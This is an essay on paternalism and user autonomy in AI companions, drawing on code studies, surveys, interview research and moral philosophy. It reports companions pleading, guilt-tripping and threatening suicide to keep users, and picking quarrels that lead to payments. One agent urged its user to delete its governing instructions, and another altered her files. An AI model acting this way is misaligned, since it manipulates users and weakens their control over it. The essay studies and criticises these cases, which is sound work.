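# Paternalism and autonomy in AI companions: how far a system should interpret its user

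## How an AI companion builds an account of its user

An AI companion is a conversational system that a person uses over time as a friend, partner or confidant. Many companions remember information about their users and use it to form an account of who each person is, what they feel and what they want. The system draws on this account when it replies, gives advice or starts a conversation. A good account saves people from having to explain themselves again in each conversation, but it can also lead the system to act on an interpretation of someone that the person does not share. Two concepts from moral philosophy are relevant to this risk. Autonomy is a person's capacity and standing to govern their own life by values they accept as their own. Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices without their consent and for their own good.

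### Who uses companions

Some companies build dedicated companion products, such as Replika and Character.AI. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) describes users who make a companion out of a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, by giving it a persona, supplying it with memory and keeping up the relationship themselves. General chatbots have a much larger reach. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, found that 83% of the people it counted as companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, compared with 8% for Character.AI.

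The same survey put companion users at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but it defined them broadly. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of the group reported using AI to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to it when lonely, and 31% called their chatbot a friend. Lee Rainie, who directs the centre, acknowledged in Hindustan Times' *Are we giving up on each other when we befriend AI bots?* that those who did are roughly 8% of the broader population. The poll questioned 1,000 companion users and has a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points, according to the methodology that Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title. Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026) found that 49% of American adults ever use a chatbot, so Elon's definition probably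 includes about half of all chatbot users.

The habit is more widespread among young people. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that 33% in the median country had used AI as company or as a friend, and that the share was 50% among daily users of AI. The samples were not random in 14 of the 16 countries (Infobae, *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots*, 2026), so the figures describe the people who answered better than they describe whole populations. Young people who used AI for company also had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness. The researchers, quoted in Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether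 AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

All these figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Counterfeit Connections*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that 19% of American adults have chatted with an AI system that simulates a romantic partner. In the Elon survey, 9% of companion users had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months, or between 2% and 3% of adults online. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media use, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and over half used one at least a few times a month, according to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*.

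How well people believe these systems know them matters most for interpretation. In the Elon survey, 43% of companion users agreed that AI understands them as a person, and 39% that it understands them better than most people do. The survey also found that 39% had told it things they would not tell anyone else, and 39% had used it to think about their career or education. One respondent, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey*, trusts the AI because "he's completely aware of who I am".

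### From conversation to user model

Any awareness of this kind that a companion has across months depends largely on stored text. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes one-off exchanges, which leave nothing behind, from persistent agents that keep a state, remember past interactions and adapt. The user model is the part of that state that concerns the user, a stored account that the companion draws on when it replies or acts. Feng and her co-authors documented how a range of open-source systems build a user model. The details differ, but the same sequence of steps recurs.

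Ana, a hypothetical student, asks her AI companion in January to hold her to finishing medical school.

The software first saves the exchange. For example, dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for existing chatbots, keeps a running timeline of the conversation and reloads it later. A language model then follows instructions to extract certain information from the saved text. In Leon, a personal assistant, the model looks for facts, preferences and commitments, so Ana's request might become a line like "Ana has asked me to hold her to finishing medical school".

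The model can stop there or add its own conclusions. The companion app Miru has its model collect impressions of the user, including emotional triggers and habits. Such a system might infer from the same January evening that Ana doubts herself under pressure, and store that conclusion even though she never said it.

Each entry then goes into a file or database, often with labels. Sentient, another assistant, sorts facts by area of life and marks them as long-lasting or short-lived. Ombre Brain, a memory component that plugs into other programs, scores each memory by how important, how pleasant or unpleasant, and how intense it was.

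Entries change after that. Sentient merges duplicates and resolves contradictions. GAIA, also an assistant, retires temporary facts once they expire. The companion pulse writes a new version of a fact and marks the old one as superseded.

When Ana next writes, the software selects some of the stored entries. mcp-memory-service, another plug-in component, searches by meaning, so a message about exams could bring up the January request even if the two had no words in common. The software then places the selected entries in the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes a reply. Ana sees the reply but not which entries shaped it.

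The account now contains stated records, which repeat what the user said, such as Ana's request, and inferred records, which hold what the system concluded about her, such as the line about self-doubt. They differ in whether Ana could have checked them. She knows what she asked for in January and could recognise a distorted version of it, but she has never confirmed the line about self-doubt and may not know it exists. An inferred record may well be right, and a stated record can be wrong, because the model may have paraphrased badly or Ana may have since changed her mind.

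### What twelve code repositories record, revise and forget

Feng, Xiao and Shen's study (November 2026) is valuable because it examines the software behind the conversation. The researchers followed leads from social media and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 93 projects that met their criteria and chose twelve. Psycheros, Miru, N.E.K.O and pulse present the agent as a friend, partner or character, while Leon, Sentient, OpenClaw and GAIA present it as help with tasks. Letta Code serves both purposes, and dylan-heartbeat, Ombre Brain and mcp-memory-service are components for use inside other systems. The researchers read the code, prompts, settings and documentation, and compared the projects on memory, identity, contact with the user, background activity and actions outside the conversation.

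Companions and assistants share most of their machinery but differ in what they may record. The instructions for GAIA, an assistant, count only the user's own statements as evidence and exclude the assistant's claims, which keeps its guesses from being stored as facts about the user. Miru, a companion, stores the impressions that its model forms. Psycheros, another companion, asks a model to save moments for their emotional tone and their significance to the relationship. The groups overlap, though. N.E.K.O is a companion, yet it preserves the user's corrections and, in one of its modes, skips stretches of conversation in which the user took no part. Sentient is an assistant, yet it records facts about health and relationships. A developer can evidently build a companion that is careful about its sources, but a user cannot tell from a warm and knowing reply whether the developer did so.

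Several systems also update their records while the user is away. Sentient waits until the user is idle, then reconciles its entries and may refresh the whole user model. OpenClaw has an optional job, labelled "dreaming", that moves recent memories into a lasting file without notifying anyone. pulse keeps separate journals about itself, the user and the relationship, and prompts the model to revise any entry left unchanged for 30 days. After 90 days, the prompt puts more emphasis on growth. An entry about Ana left unchanged since January would have passed both thresholds by June. She could return after a week of exams and find that her companion interprets her differently, without being told what had changed.

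A companion can treat a user's absence as evidence about the user. Miru's prompt instructs the model to treat silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. While the app runs, its estimate of the user's mood also changes as the gap grows, so Miru records an emotional state even for someone who is merely busy. pulse handles the gap more soberly in one respect, because it gives the model the time since the user last wrote so that the reply does not treat a days-old message as if the conversation had only paused. pulse also wakes the model on a timer during the gap and saves a note about the interval, even when the model chooses to rest, but these notes describe the agent's own time and not the user.

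These systems rarely erase what they "forget". pulse and GAIA keep superseded facts in storage next to the current ones. Leon marks a record as deleted and removes it permanently only after a retention period. In Ombre Brain, memories fade according to a formula and move to an archive, except those that are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. So a detail the user wanted to keep can fade while a moment they would rather forget stays. If Ana made her January request calmly and then had one terrible night in March, emotional intensity alone would make the system more likely to retain the night than the request.

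### When the user says no

A refusal is the plainest thing a user can tell a companion about what they want, so how the companion handles it is a fair test of how much the user's word counts. Feng and colleagues found four quite different ways of handling refusals.

| System | What happens after the user declines | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | The next invitation to a mini-game comes after a longer wait | Code that applies the waiting time |
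| Leon (assistant) | Similar suggestions come less often and further apart | Code, once a model has judged that the reply was a refusal |
| GAIA (assistant) | The model should not repeat the offer | An instruction in the prompt |
| Miru (companion) | The user's response enters the record of the relationship | How later replies draw on that record |

Code can block a message every time its conditions hold, while an instruction in a prompt works only as long as the model follows it. Leon enforces refusals in code, but a model still has to decide what the user meant, and it could misread "maybe later" as a yes or a no. Miru interprets a refusal and records it as a note on how close the user and the companion are. The researchers found no code that shows this note to the user.

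Systems also differ in whether they control unprompted messages through code or prompts. N.E.K.O's code pauses contact after the user says goodbye. In contrast, dylan-heartbeat messages the user by default. The model must produce an explicit marker to stay silent, and almost anything else it writes goes to the user's phone. The assistants generally need a useful purpose to make contact, whereas under Miru's prompts a long silence is reason enough for a light greeting. Rejecting a "thinking of you" message may feel more like a snub than dismissing a bad reminder as unhelpful.

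The researchers read the code without running it, so they describe what these systems are set up to do, not what the models did in practice. They also picked the twelve projects for contrast, so "four companions out of four" is not a rate for companions in general. The larger limitation is that they could not inspect the code of commercial systems, which most people who use AI for company use. The study establishes that designs of this kind exist and that they look alike from inside a conversation, but we still don't know which of them ChatGPT, Replika or Character.AI resembles.

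### What ten builders knew and felt

The second half of the study gives some reason to doubt that the problem shrinks once users understand how a companion works. Feng and her co-authors interviewed ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified their own companions and had kept up relationships with them for three months to two years. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner. Six had no programming experience when they began.

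Participants understood what they had set up and still experienced the agent as someone with a perspective. One had mentioned in passing her regret about a school she never attended. After a scheduled wake-up, the agent searched the school's website, which moved her. She knew that her timer had woken the model, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". The paper concludes that people see autonomy in exactly those decisions that the configuration leaves to the model.

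That impression affected what the women allowed. One deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions that govern the model, after her agent described the text as too controlling and made what she called a "strong suggestion" to delete it. Another connected an email account so that her agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. The women still set some limits despite their affection. One let her agent act freely when ordering a takeaway but required her confirmation at the end, and another demanded changes after her agent revealed her occupation in a forum post. They tended to set firm limits late. One woman restricted her agent to read-only access only after it had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection.

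Being misread also hurt. One participant felt hurt when her agent failed to understand or remember her, even though she recognized the failure as an engineering fault. Another noticed that her agent no longer interpreted her memories in the way she was used to, and suspected that the underlying model had changed. She tried to repair the agent, then stopped using it for a while.

The participants were ten women from one social media platform, nearly all in romantic relationships with their agents. They cannot represent companion users in general, and the researchers did not check their descriptions of their own systems. But they had unusual knowledge of these systems and control over them. If knowing how a companion works did not stop them from taking its output as the view of someone who knew them, a notice that the companion is an AI seems unlikely to stop a user who has never seen a prompt.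 The paper argues that records about the user, including inferences, should stay open to inspection and correction however intimate the relationship. This depends on controls over memory, which also involve the provider, the company that runs a companion and sets its rules and defaults.

### Ana in June

Late one evening in June, Ana, the invented medical student, writes to her companion. She sounds tired and says she wants to leave medical school and make music. The companion still has her January request, and it could do at least five things.

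1. It could take her at her word and help her plan: whom to tell at the university, what to live on, how to begin.
2. It could ask her what has changed, and whether she still wants to be held to what she said in January.
3. It could remind her of the January request, in her own words, and leave the decision with her.
4. It could steer her without saying so, by dwelling on the parts of medicine she used to enjoy, passing quickly over music and suggesting that she wait until after the exams.
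5. It could contact someone else, such as her sister or a tutor, if she has connected it to her email.

Systems like those in the study could do any of the five, and the choice depends heavily on which entries the software retrieves. If it retrieves only the stated record from January, a reminder looks like simple obedience, since Ana asked for exactly that. If it also retrieves the line about self-doubt under pressure, her message starts to look like a symptom, and quiet steering can pass for kindness. Even "sounding tired" is an inference that the system would have to draw from the hour, the short sentences or the spelling, because Ana did not say that she was tired.

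The options also differ in how much Ana can do about them. She can reject a reminder or decline to answer a question, though a companion that asked again every time she mentioned music would be pressuring her. She cannot object to steering that she does not notice. Correcting the user model later cannot undo a message to her sister. Taking Ana at her word avoids these problems but risks ignoring the one thing she asked for earlier, perhaps with an evening like this in mind.

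Even with a perfect transcript of both conversations, the companion would still have to decide whose account of Ana should guide it. Her words in January, her words in June, the system's conclusions about her and the provider's rules can each support a different response.

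## When interpretation becomes paternalism

Nobody can help another person without interpreting what they say. If Ana types "move it to Thursday", her companion has to work out what "it" refers to, and she would hardly call that an intrusion. Whether interpretation becomes paternalism depends partly on how far it goes beyond the user's literal words, and even more on what the system does with the interpretation.

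### A scale of interpretation

A companion might do any of four things, listed here by how far they go beyond what Ana said.

1. It resolves an ambiguous request. "It" probably means the revision session in her calendar. Ana sees the result at once and can correct it.
2. It infers the goal behind a request. Ana asks for a summary of how kidneys work, and the companion assumes that she has an exam and adds practice questions. A wrong guess costs her a few seconds.
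3. It infers a trait or an identity. After several late conversations it concludes that she doubts herself under pressure, or that she is a musician at heart. No single request can show this conclusion to be wrong, and it can colour every later reply.
4. It acts on that inference unasked. Having filed her as a musician at heart, it stops mentioning medical school deadlines.

Software already reaches the far end of this scale, as in the unprompted messages that Feng and colleagues traced in companions' code. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from their behaviour and uses those inferences to generate actions without involving the user along the way. The paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism, noting that AI outputs often sound authoritative, which hides the subjective judgements behind them. It suggests letting users edit what the system proposes.

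A companion can go far up the scale without being paternalistic. It could infer that Ana doubts herself and then ask her whether that is right, which leaves the answer to her. It could also be paternalistic at the very bottom of the scale. If she writes "cancel Friday" when Friday has both a lecture and a band rehearsal, a companion might cancel the rehearsal because it thinks the lecture is better for her, and present this as what she meant. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) points out that systems increasingly act on people's behalf without their awareness, and argues that the line between help and interference should stay visible to users. In the Friday example, Ana would see only what looked like an honest mistake.

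### Dworkin's three conditions

Discussions of paternalism often start from a definition by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting, Z when:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy (interference);
- X does so without Y's consent (no consent);
- X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good (improvement).

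The short names follow *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024), which treats the conditions as jointly sufficient. Ana's companion could have responded to her June message in five ways: by helping her plan, asking what had changed, reminding her of January, steering her quietly, or contacting someone else.

Dworkin's clear cases of interference include threats, lies, imposed requirements and withholding information that the person has a right to. Helping Ana plan or asking her a question does none of these things. A reminder in her own words might sway her, but it takes no option away. Quiet steering is harder to classify because the companion tells no lie and blocks nothing. Under one test Dworkin discusses, an influence limits autonomy if the person would reject it on becoming aware of it and it would then stop working. Ana would probably resent a companion that hurried past music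 on purpose, and once she noticed, the steering would mostly stop working. Messaging her sister wouldn't stop Ana from leaving, but it would take away her control over who hears the news and when.

Dworkin's consent condition requires the absence of consent, not a refusal, so an act can meet it when the person knows nothing about the act, as with the steering. Ana did consent to reminders in January, and even if her June message withdraws that consent, a single reminder is a mild way to find out whether it does. The email is harder to judge because she connected the account herself. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that, in delegated work, keeping the final choice over whether to use what an assistant has made does not by itself give the user control over the action it carries out. Ana let the software send email, but that did not amount to agreeing to this particular email.

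The improvement condition concerns motive. Steering meets it if the aim is to spare Ana a mistake, but not if the aim is to keep a paying subscriber. The word "believes" is also a problem, since a companion may not believe anything. For now, X can stand for the provider, who chose the rule the companion follows.

On this reading, the steering and the message to Ana's sister can both be paternalistic, while planning, asking and reminding normally are not. Planning can become paternalistic because the conditions also cover "omitting" something. If a companion helped Ana plan her exit but left out a strict rule on readmission so as not to upset her, it would be withholding something she needed to know. It would then meet all three conditions, even though it appeared to do exactly what she wanted.

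### Soft and hard, weak and strong

Not all paternalism is equally objectionable, and philosophers use two separate distinctions to sort it.

Soft paternalism intervenes only where a choice may be uninformed or involuntary. Dworkin uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger, and let him go if he does. Suppose Ana tells her AI companion at two in the morning to submit her university withdrawal form, adding that she can always come back next year, but the university's rules don't guarantee that. A soft paternalist companion would hold the form, show her the rule and ask again. A hard paternalist companion would keep holding the form even after she had read the rule, slept on it and confirmed her decision.

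Weak paternalism corrects the means that people choose to reach their own ends. Ana wants to pass her exams and asks for a timetable with four nights of revision and no sleep. A weak paternalist companion would add sleep without telling her, because going without it would hurt her chances of passing. Strong paternalism corrects the ends themselves. Ana asks for a list of music courses, and the companion leaves out the full-time ones because it treats a career in music as a mistake. *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) draws a related distinction between mistakes by the person's own standards and mistakes by someone else's.

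The distinctions cut across each other. Secretly adding sleep to the timetable of an alert, well-informed Ana would be weak and hard at once.

Soft paternalism has the best reputation of these, and van Oosterum notes that some philosophers don't count it as paternalism at all. That makes it a tempting justification for a companion's interventions, because the user model can nearly always supply a reason to doubt that a choice was voluntary, such as the hour, the short sentences or the line about self-doubt. But soft paternalism permits less than this suggests. In the version that Dworkin takes from Joel Feinberg, one may provide information or point out faulty reasoning, and must then respect the choice if it is voluntary. Ana's tiredness might justify asking her a question or waiting a night, but it can't justify steering her, because steering doesn't establish whether she means what she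 says.

### Three accounts of autonomy

Dworkin's definition mentions autonomy without settling what it is, and the main accounts would have the companion look at different facts about Ana.

On one account, people are autonomous when they live by aims that they endorse on reflection. The June message should then be judged by whether Ana endorses it on reflection. The late hour proves little, because she may have been thinking about music for years. The January request doesn't automatically take priority either, since she could have made it to please her parents.

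Another account adds the condition that the person's aims must not come from manipulation. Suppose the companion has praised Ana's songs for months because she writes longer messages when the subject is music. She may now wholeheartedly endorse a musical career. That would satisfy the reflective account, but someone who cares about independence would want to know how she came to endorse it. But everyone's aims have causes, and a friend's praise is not normally manipulation. Dworkin reports widespread disagreement about which influences are manipulative and when they are wrong, so this account depends on a distinction that nobody has drawn convincingly.

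Relational accounts start from the observation that nobody decides alone. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) use a "scaffolded" model, in which autonomous decisions depend on supports such as other people's advice, maps and calculators. They argue that a well-designed language model could strengthen a patient's autonomy by explaining information and helping to clarify values. If that is right, a companion that tells Ana "it's your decision" and says no more may do less for her autonomy than one that spends an hour on the question with her. However, they are writing about informed consent in medicine, where there is a defined decision and a clinician in charge. Ana's companion has neither. They also list the authenticity of the choice and the need for human oversight as open problems.

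The accounts differ most sharply over the steering. Someone who relies on endorsement alone might accept it if Ana would approve afterwards. On the independence account, it is unacceptable even if she is later grateful, because it bypassed her reasoning. A defender of scaffolding should reject it too, because it prevents the thinking that scaffolding is meant to support. The accounts also differ over immediate help with planning, which respects Ana's independence but may skip the reflection that matters on the other two accounts. Asking her what has changed does well on all three.

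### Why paternalism is wrong, when it is

Suppose the steering works, and ten years later Ana is a doctor and happy about it. Many people would still feel that the companion had wronged her. Philosophers offer at least three explanations, some of which fit software better than others.

#### A low opinion of her judgement

Paternalism may be wrong because it is insulting. Under Seanna Shiffrin's definition, quoted in *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018), a paternalist substitutes their own judgement or agency for another person's, on matters within that person's legitimate control, because they regard their own as in some respect superior. Jonathan Quong similarly holds that acting on a negative judgement about someone's capacities diminishes their moral status. Fox (2019) discusses why paternalism feels insulting even when its motives are benevolent, but also argues that real care makes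 the paternalist less blameworthy.

One weakness of the insult explanation is that the supposedly insulting belief may be true. If a friend asks for a loan and you are sure he will spend it badly, you may be right, and there is nothing wrong with a true belief. As van Oosterum explains, David Enoch therefore argues that the wrong lies in acting on the belief, because the friend has the right to decide what happens in his own life. Groll once held an insult-based view and now more or less accepts the criticisms of it.

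With a companion, it is also unclear who is insulting the user. If the system has no opinions, nobody in the conversation looks down on Ana. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* denies that a robot's paternalistic act is morally equivalent to a human's, and draws on P. F. Strawson's work on the attitudes, such as resentment, that people take towards one another as participants in a relationship. But somebody may have written an instruction to protect users from rash decisions, and that person presumably had a view of users. A Uehiro Oxford Institute post about AI in the care of older people describes how age bias enters such systems through designers' beliefs or through the data. If the bias came from the data, there may be no individual who ever held the low opinion reflected in the system's behaviour.

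The distance between the paternalist and the person also matters. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues against Quong that a state does not diminish citizens' moral status by acting on a justified negative judgement about their capacities. General laws carry less risk of stigma and avoid a problematic dynamic between two individuals. A provider could claim the same advantages for a general rule, such as a one-day wait before any companion submits a resignation, but not for a companion that slows Ana down because of a note in her file that she doubts herself. That companion singles her out within what she may regard as a friendship.

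#### Decisions that are hers

A second explanation, which Groll quotes from Feinberg, is that a person's life belongs to that person, who must therefore decide what to do with it. In LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina knows more than Ursula about universities and steers her towards one. Ursula might admit that Tina is the better judge and still deny that Tina is entitled to guide her choice. Ana could likewise grant that her companion knows more than she does about medical careers, and perhaps about her own moods since January, without giving it any say over whether she leaves.

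Akhlaghi claims that people have a special right to make life-changing choices for themselves, grounded in the value of "autonomous self-making". *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* replies that he has not shown that this right exists. Ana probably doesn't need it, because ordinary authority over her own career is enough.

Groll's own version is more demanding. In his example, Fatima is losing her hearing and wants to drive to a very loud concert. Her friend Rob hides the keys to his own car so that she can't go. Rob takes nothing that belongs to her, but Groll thinks he violates her right, as a competent person, to be the only one who acts solely or overridingly for her own good. Other people need authorisation to act this way, though it is often implicit, as with presents and surprise parties. People in close relationships have broad permission to look after each other. A professor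 has narrower permission, which covers making students hand in drafts.

Ana's January request resembles the permission a student gives a professor, because it lets the companion push her on one task. In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard reject the idea that intimacy, such as months of close conversation might create, widens that permission, even between people. They consider six possible grounds for the idea, including shared projects and better knowledge of the other person, and find that none supports it. Groll's argument doesn't transfer easily to Ana's case either, because partners in a couple each give the other some authority, whereas Ana receives none over the companion or the company that runs it.

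This explanation fits software better than the one based on insult. If a companion cancels Ana's enrolment, it has taken a decision that was hers to make, whether or not the software has a motive. Groll's version depends on the helper's motive, so applying it to a companion means examining the provider's motives.

#### Using her good without her authority

Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers the third explanation in *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026). According to the abstract published by LSE (2026), Parry argues that competent people have a right over how others may use their good, similar in structure to the right people have to control how others use their bodies and property. Van Oosterum, drawing on an earlier manuscript, explains that "using" someone's good means justifying an action by saying that it would be good for that person.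 Just as consent can make it permissible to touch someone's body, a person's refusal of a benefit can prevent others from using that benefit to justify what they do.

A provider could apply this as a test by asking whether it has any reason to message Ana's sister other than the benefit to Ana, such as a threat to somebody else or a legal duty. If it has none, and Ana has competently refused this kind of help, the provider has no justification for sending the message, however much it would help her.

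Of the three explanations, this theory probably applies best to a system that may have no inner attitude, because, as van Oosterum stresses, it makes no reference to the paternalist's motives. It is enough to ask whether Ana authorised the reasons the provider gives for the behaviour, without establishing what a language model thinks of her.

It is less clear what follows when Ana has said nothing. Parry (2024), in a Cambridge talk with the same title, spoke of cases where people "reject beneficial intervention". According to the 2026 abstract, others also trespass when they try to benefit us "without adequately consulting our will". The later wording matters a great deal for companions, because users can't reject steering they don't know about. A provider might use the talk's wording to argue that Ana never objected, but under the later wording it would have to show that it asked her.

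Van Oosterum objects that the theory is too strict. He adapts a case from Richard Arneson about Tom, a competent adult who wants to kill himself over a passing disappointment. Tom knows that he will probably change his mind, and he refuses all help. Most of us would want to stop him, yet under the theory his refusal seems to rule out the only justification for doing so. A defender could answer that stopping Tom would wrong him but still be justified, much as we wrong a friend by breaking a promise in order to help an accident victim. Van Oosterum prefers to drop the idea that a refusal rules out appeals to a person's well-being, and to weigh that well-being against their autonomy instead. The two views give much the same result for Ana. Nothing comparable to Tom's life is at stake in a change of career, so even weighing her well-being against her autonomy favours her authority.

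### Persuasion, nudges and manipulation

The companion can still tell Ana that leaving in June looks like a mistake, and say why. Dworkin describes ideal rational persuasion as a case where a person believes she has been given reasons, the reasons do support her choice, and she acts because of them. Open argument of this kind leaves the decision to Ana. The means of influence matter too. Cholbi (2016) observes that Mill sometimes objects to particular ways of influencing people and sometimes to any interference with their liberty.

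*Who's in Charge?* (2026) sorts assistants' replies into types. In one of the gentler types, the assistant directs users back to their own values ("What matters most to you here?"), and in another it tells them plainly that the decision is theirs. A companion can still steer users with such phrases. It would be steering Ana, for example, if it asked what mattered most to her only when she mentioned music and never when she mentioned medicine.

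Nudges fall between argument and trickery. They change how a choice appears without removing options or altering the incentives much. Dworkin distinguishes them by how much people can see. Pupils in a cafeteria can see that the fruit is at eye level, but may not know that someone put it there to get them to eat more of it. A companion could disclose both the arrangement and its purpose by saying, "I've put medicine first because in January you asked me to hold you to it." Ana could then object. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well after people learned that it had been set deliberately. If that holds more widely, providers can't justify secrecy by saying that disclosure would spoil the effect.

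Manipulation for profit can use the same techniques as paternalism, but the two differ in whose interests they serve. Interviewed by Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology describes dark patterns in chatbots as interactions that nudge users in a direction that puts the company's interest first. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) writes that AI systems that help people choose could improve their decisions, but worries that self-interested actors might use them to exploit people's biases. *The Code That Binds Us* (2024) lists the exploitation of emotional dependence among the risks of relationships with AI assistants.

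Users can't always tell whether a companion is manipulating them. Dworkin reports experiments in which people's views on whether a nudge was manipulative varied with whether they shared its political aim. Similarly, someone fond of a companion may be slow to call its behaviour manipulative, while someone who dislikes AI may see manipulation in a reminder.

### Companions that resist being left

The hardest cases are when a companion talks about care but its behaviour serves the provider. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied sixteen people from seven countries who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Some used dedicated products such as Replika, Kindroid and Character.AI, and others used ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok. The researchers interviewed each participant for about an hour. Thirteen also shared parts of their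 chat histories, chosen using prompts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation.

Many of the companions claimed to need something from the user. One participant told his companion that his studies had tired him out and asked how it was. It answered that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up asking about its worries. Another participant had to swear repeatedly that she loved her companion. A third had decided to delete the app after her exams because she no longer needed the support. She said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything".

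Some of the behaviour looked like protection. When one woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to always stand by her. Another companion told its user to change her dress before a party, and threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. Another user had created that companion, basing it on a mentally ill character in a novel, so the threat may have come more from the role than from any plan by the provider. A commercial motive is more likely where the behaviour led to a payment. One woman's companion would pick quarrels and block her, and she used up her free messages trying to make up, then had to pay for more.

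Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns," meaning interface features that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in the product's interest and not their own. They write that companies designed the systems to retain users. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because it consists of interviews and excerpts that participants selected, with nothing from inside the companies. A model trained on human romance might produce jealousy and pleading without anyone intending it. The sample is also small, and the researchers recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their relationships.

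Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School told Karpas about a larger study with similar findings. Five popular companion apps used emotionally manipulative tactics nearly 40% of the time when users said goodbye, and users who met these tactics stayed longer and wrote more. Guilt and coercion worked, but hints that the user was about to miss something worked better. However, his earlier research had found that companions make people less lonely.

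The tactics don't always succeed, either. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which appears to draw on the same sixteen people, reports that thirteen had conflicts with their companions and that several drifted away once the need had passed. One lost interest after his exams. Another, who had started her relationship after a break-up, deleted the app about two months later, when she no longer needed the distraction.

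This behaviour is mostly not paternalism on Dworkin's definition, because it fails the improvement condition. Pleading with someone to stay so that a product keeps its user is not done for that person's good. That makes it worse than paternalism, whose best excuse is concern for the other person, because here the concern may exist only in the dialogue. On Parry's account, a provider that defends the behaviour as good for the user commits a further fault, since it relies on a benefit that she never authorised it to pursue and that it may not even have been pursuing.

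Mixed cases are harder to judge. When the participant who later deleted her app said that she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her, and added that until then she would always have it. A caring friend could have said the same, but so could a product built to retain her, so the wording isn't enough to distinguish them. A companion's behavior would be more informative when the user's interests conflict with the provider's, as when she wants to cancel her subscription, end a quarrel before the free messages run out, or go to bed.

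## Who has the last word on what a person feels, intends and is

Even a companion with no commercial reason to keep its user would sometimes disagree with her. Suppose Ana's companion answers her June message by saying that she sounds exhausted and probably doesn't mean it. She writes back, "I'm not upset. I'm leaving in July. I'm a musician, really." She has said what she feels, what she intends and who she is. All three statements conflict with the user model, which lists her as distressed, likely to stay, and a medical student with a hobby.

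Interpretive authority is the standing to settle what a person feels, intends or is when accounts like these differ. Most people would give it to Ana. Philosophers call the special weight of people's statements about their own minds and identities first-person authority, and they have defended it on different grounds. People may know their own minds best, stating an intention may partly settle what the intention is, or overruling someone's account of herself may wrong her, whoever turns out to be right. The choice of ground matters here because a sufficiently accurate machine would undermine the first but not the other two.

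### Knowing one's own mind best

The most familiar argument runs as follows.

1. People know their own feelings, intentions and characters better than anyone else does.
2. When two accounts differ, we should go by the account of whoever knows better.
3. So a person's own account should prevail.

The first premise is an empirical claim, and psychologists have challenged it for half a century. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour and also asked them about their states of mind. In one, by Valins and Ray, people who feared snakes watched slides while listening to a fake heartbeat that they believed was their own. It sped up at a slide announcing an electric shock and stayed steady at pictures of snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds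 without taking them for heartbeats, as if they had concluded that snakes frightened them less than they had thought. But when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no such change.

In another experiment, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen freely moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and were unaware that they had changed their minds.

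Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people mostly explain their own reactions by picking a cause that seems plausible, as an observer could, rather than by looking inward. Insomniacs, for instance, blamed stress and overlooked hot bedrooms and irregular hours. Ana could easily be wrong in this way about why she wants to leave, blaming the music when a month of bad sleep has more to do with it. But her companion isn't obviously better placed to know, since a language model trained on what people write has presumably absorbed the same stock of plausible causes.

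They also exempt emotions, evaluations and plans from their criticism, writing that almost all psychologists and philosophers would say people know their own better than observers do. This exemption covers two of Ana's three sentences. But it is slightly at odds with their own review, because in most of the studies people's behaviour changed while their reports of their evaluations and motives did not. Perhaps people's feelings did change and their reports did not reflect it, or perhaps their behaviour changed without a change of feeling.

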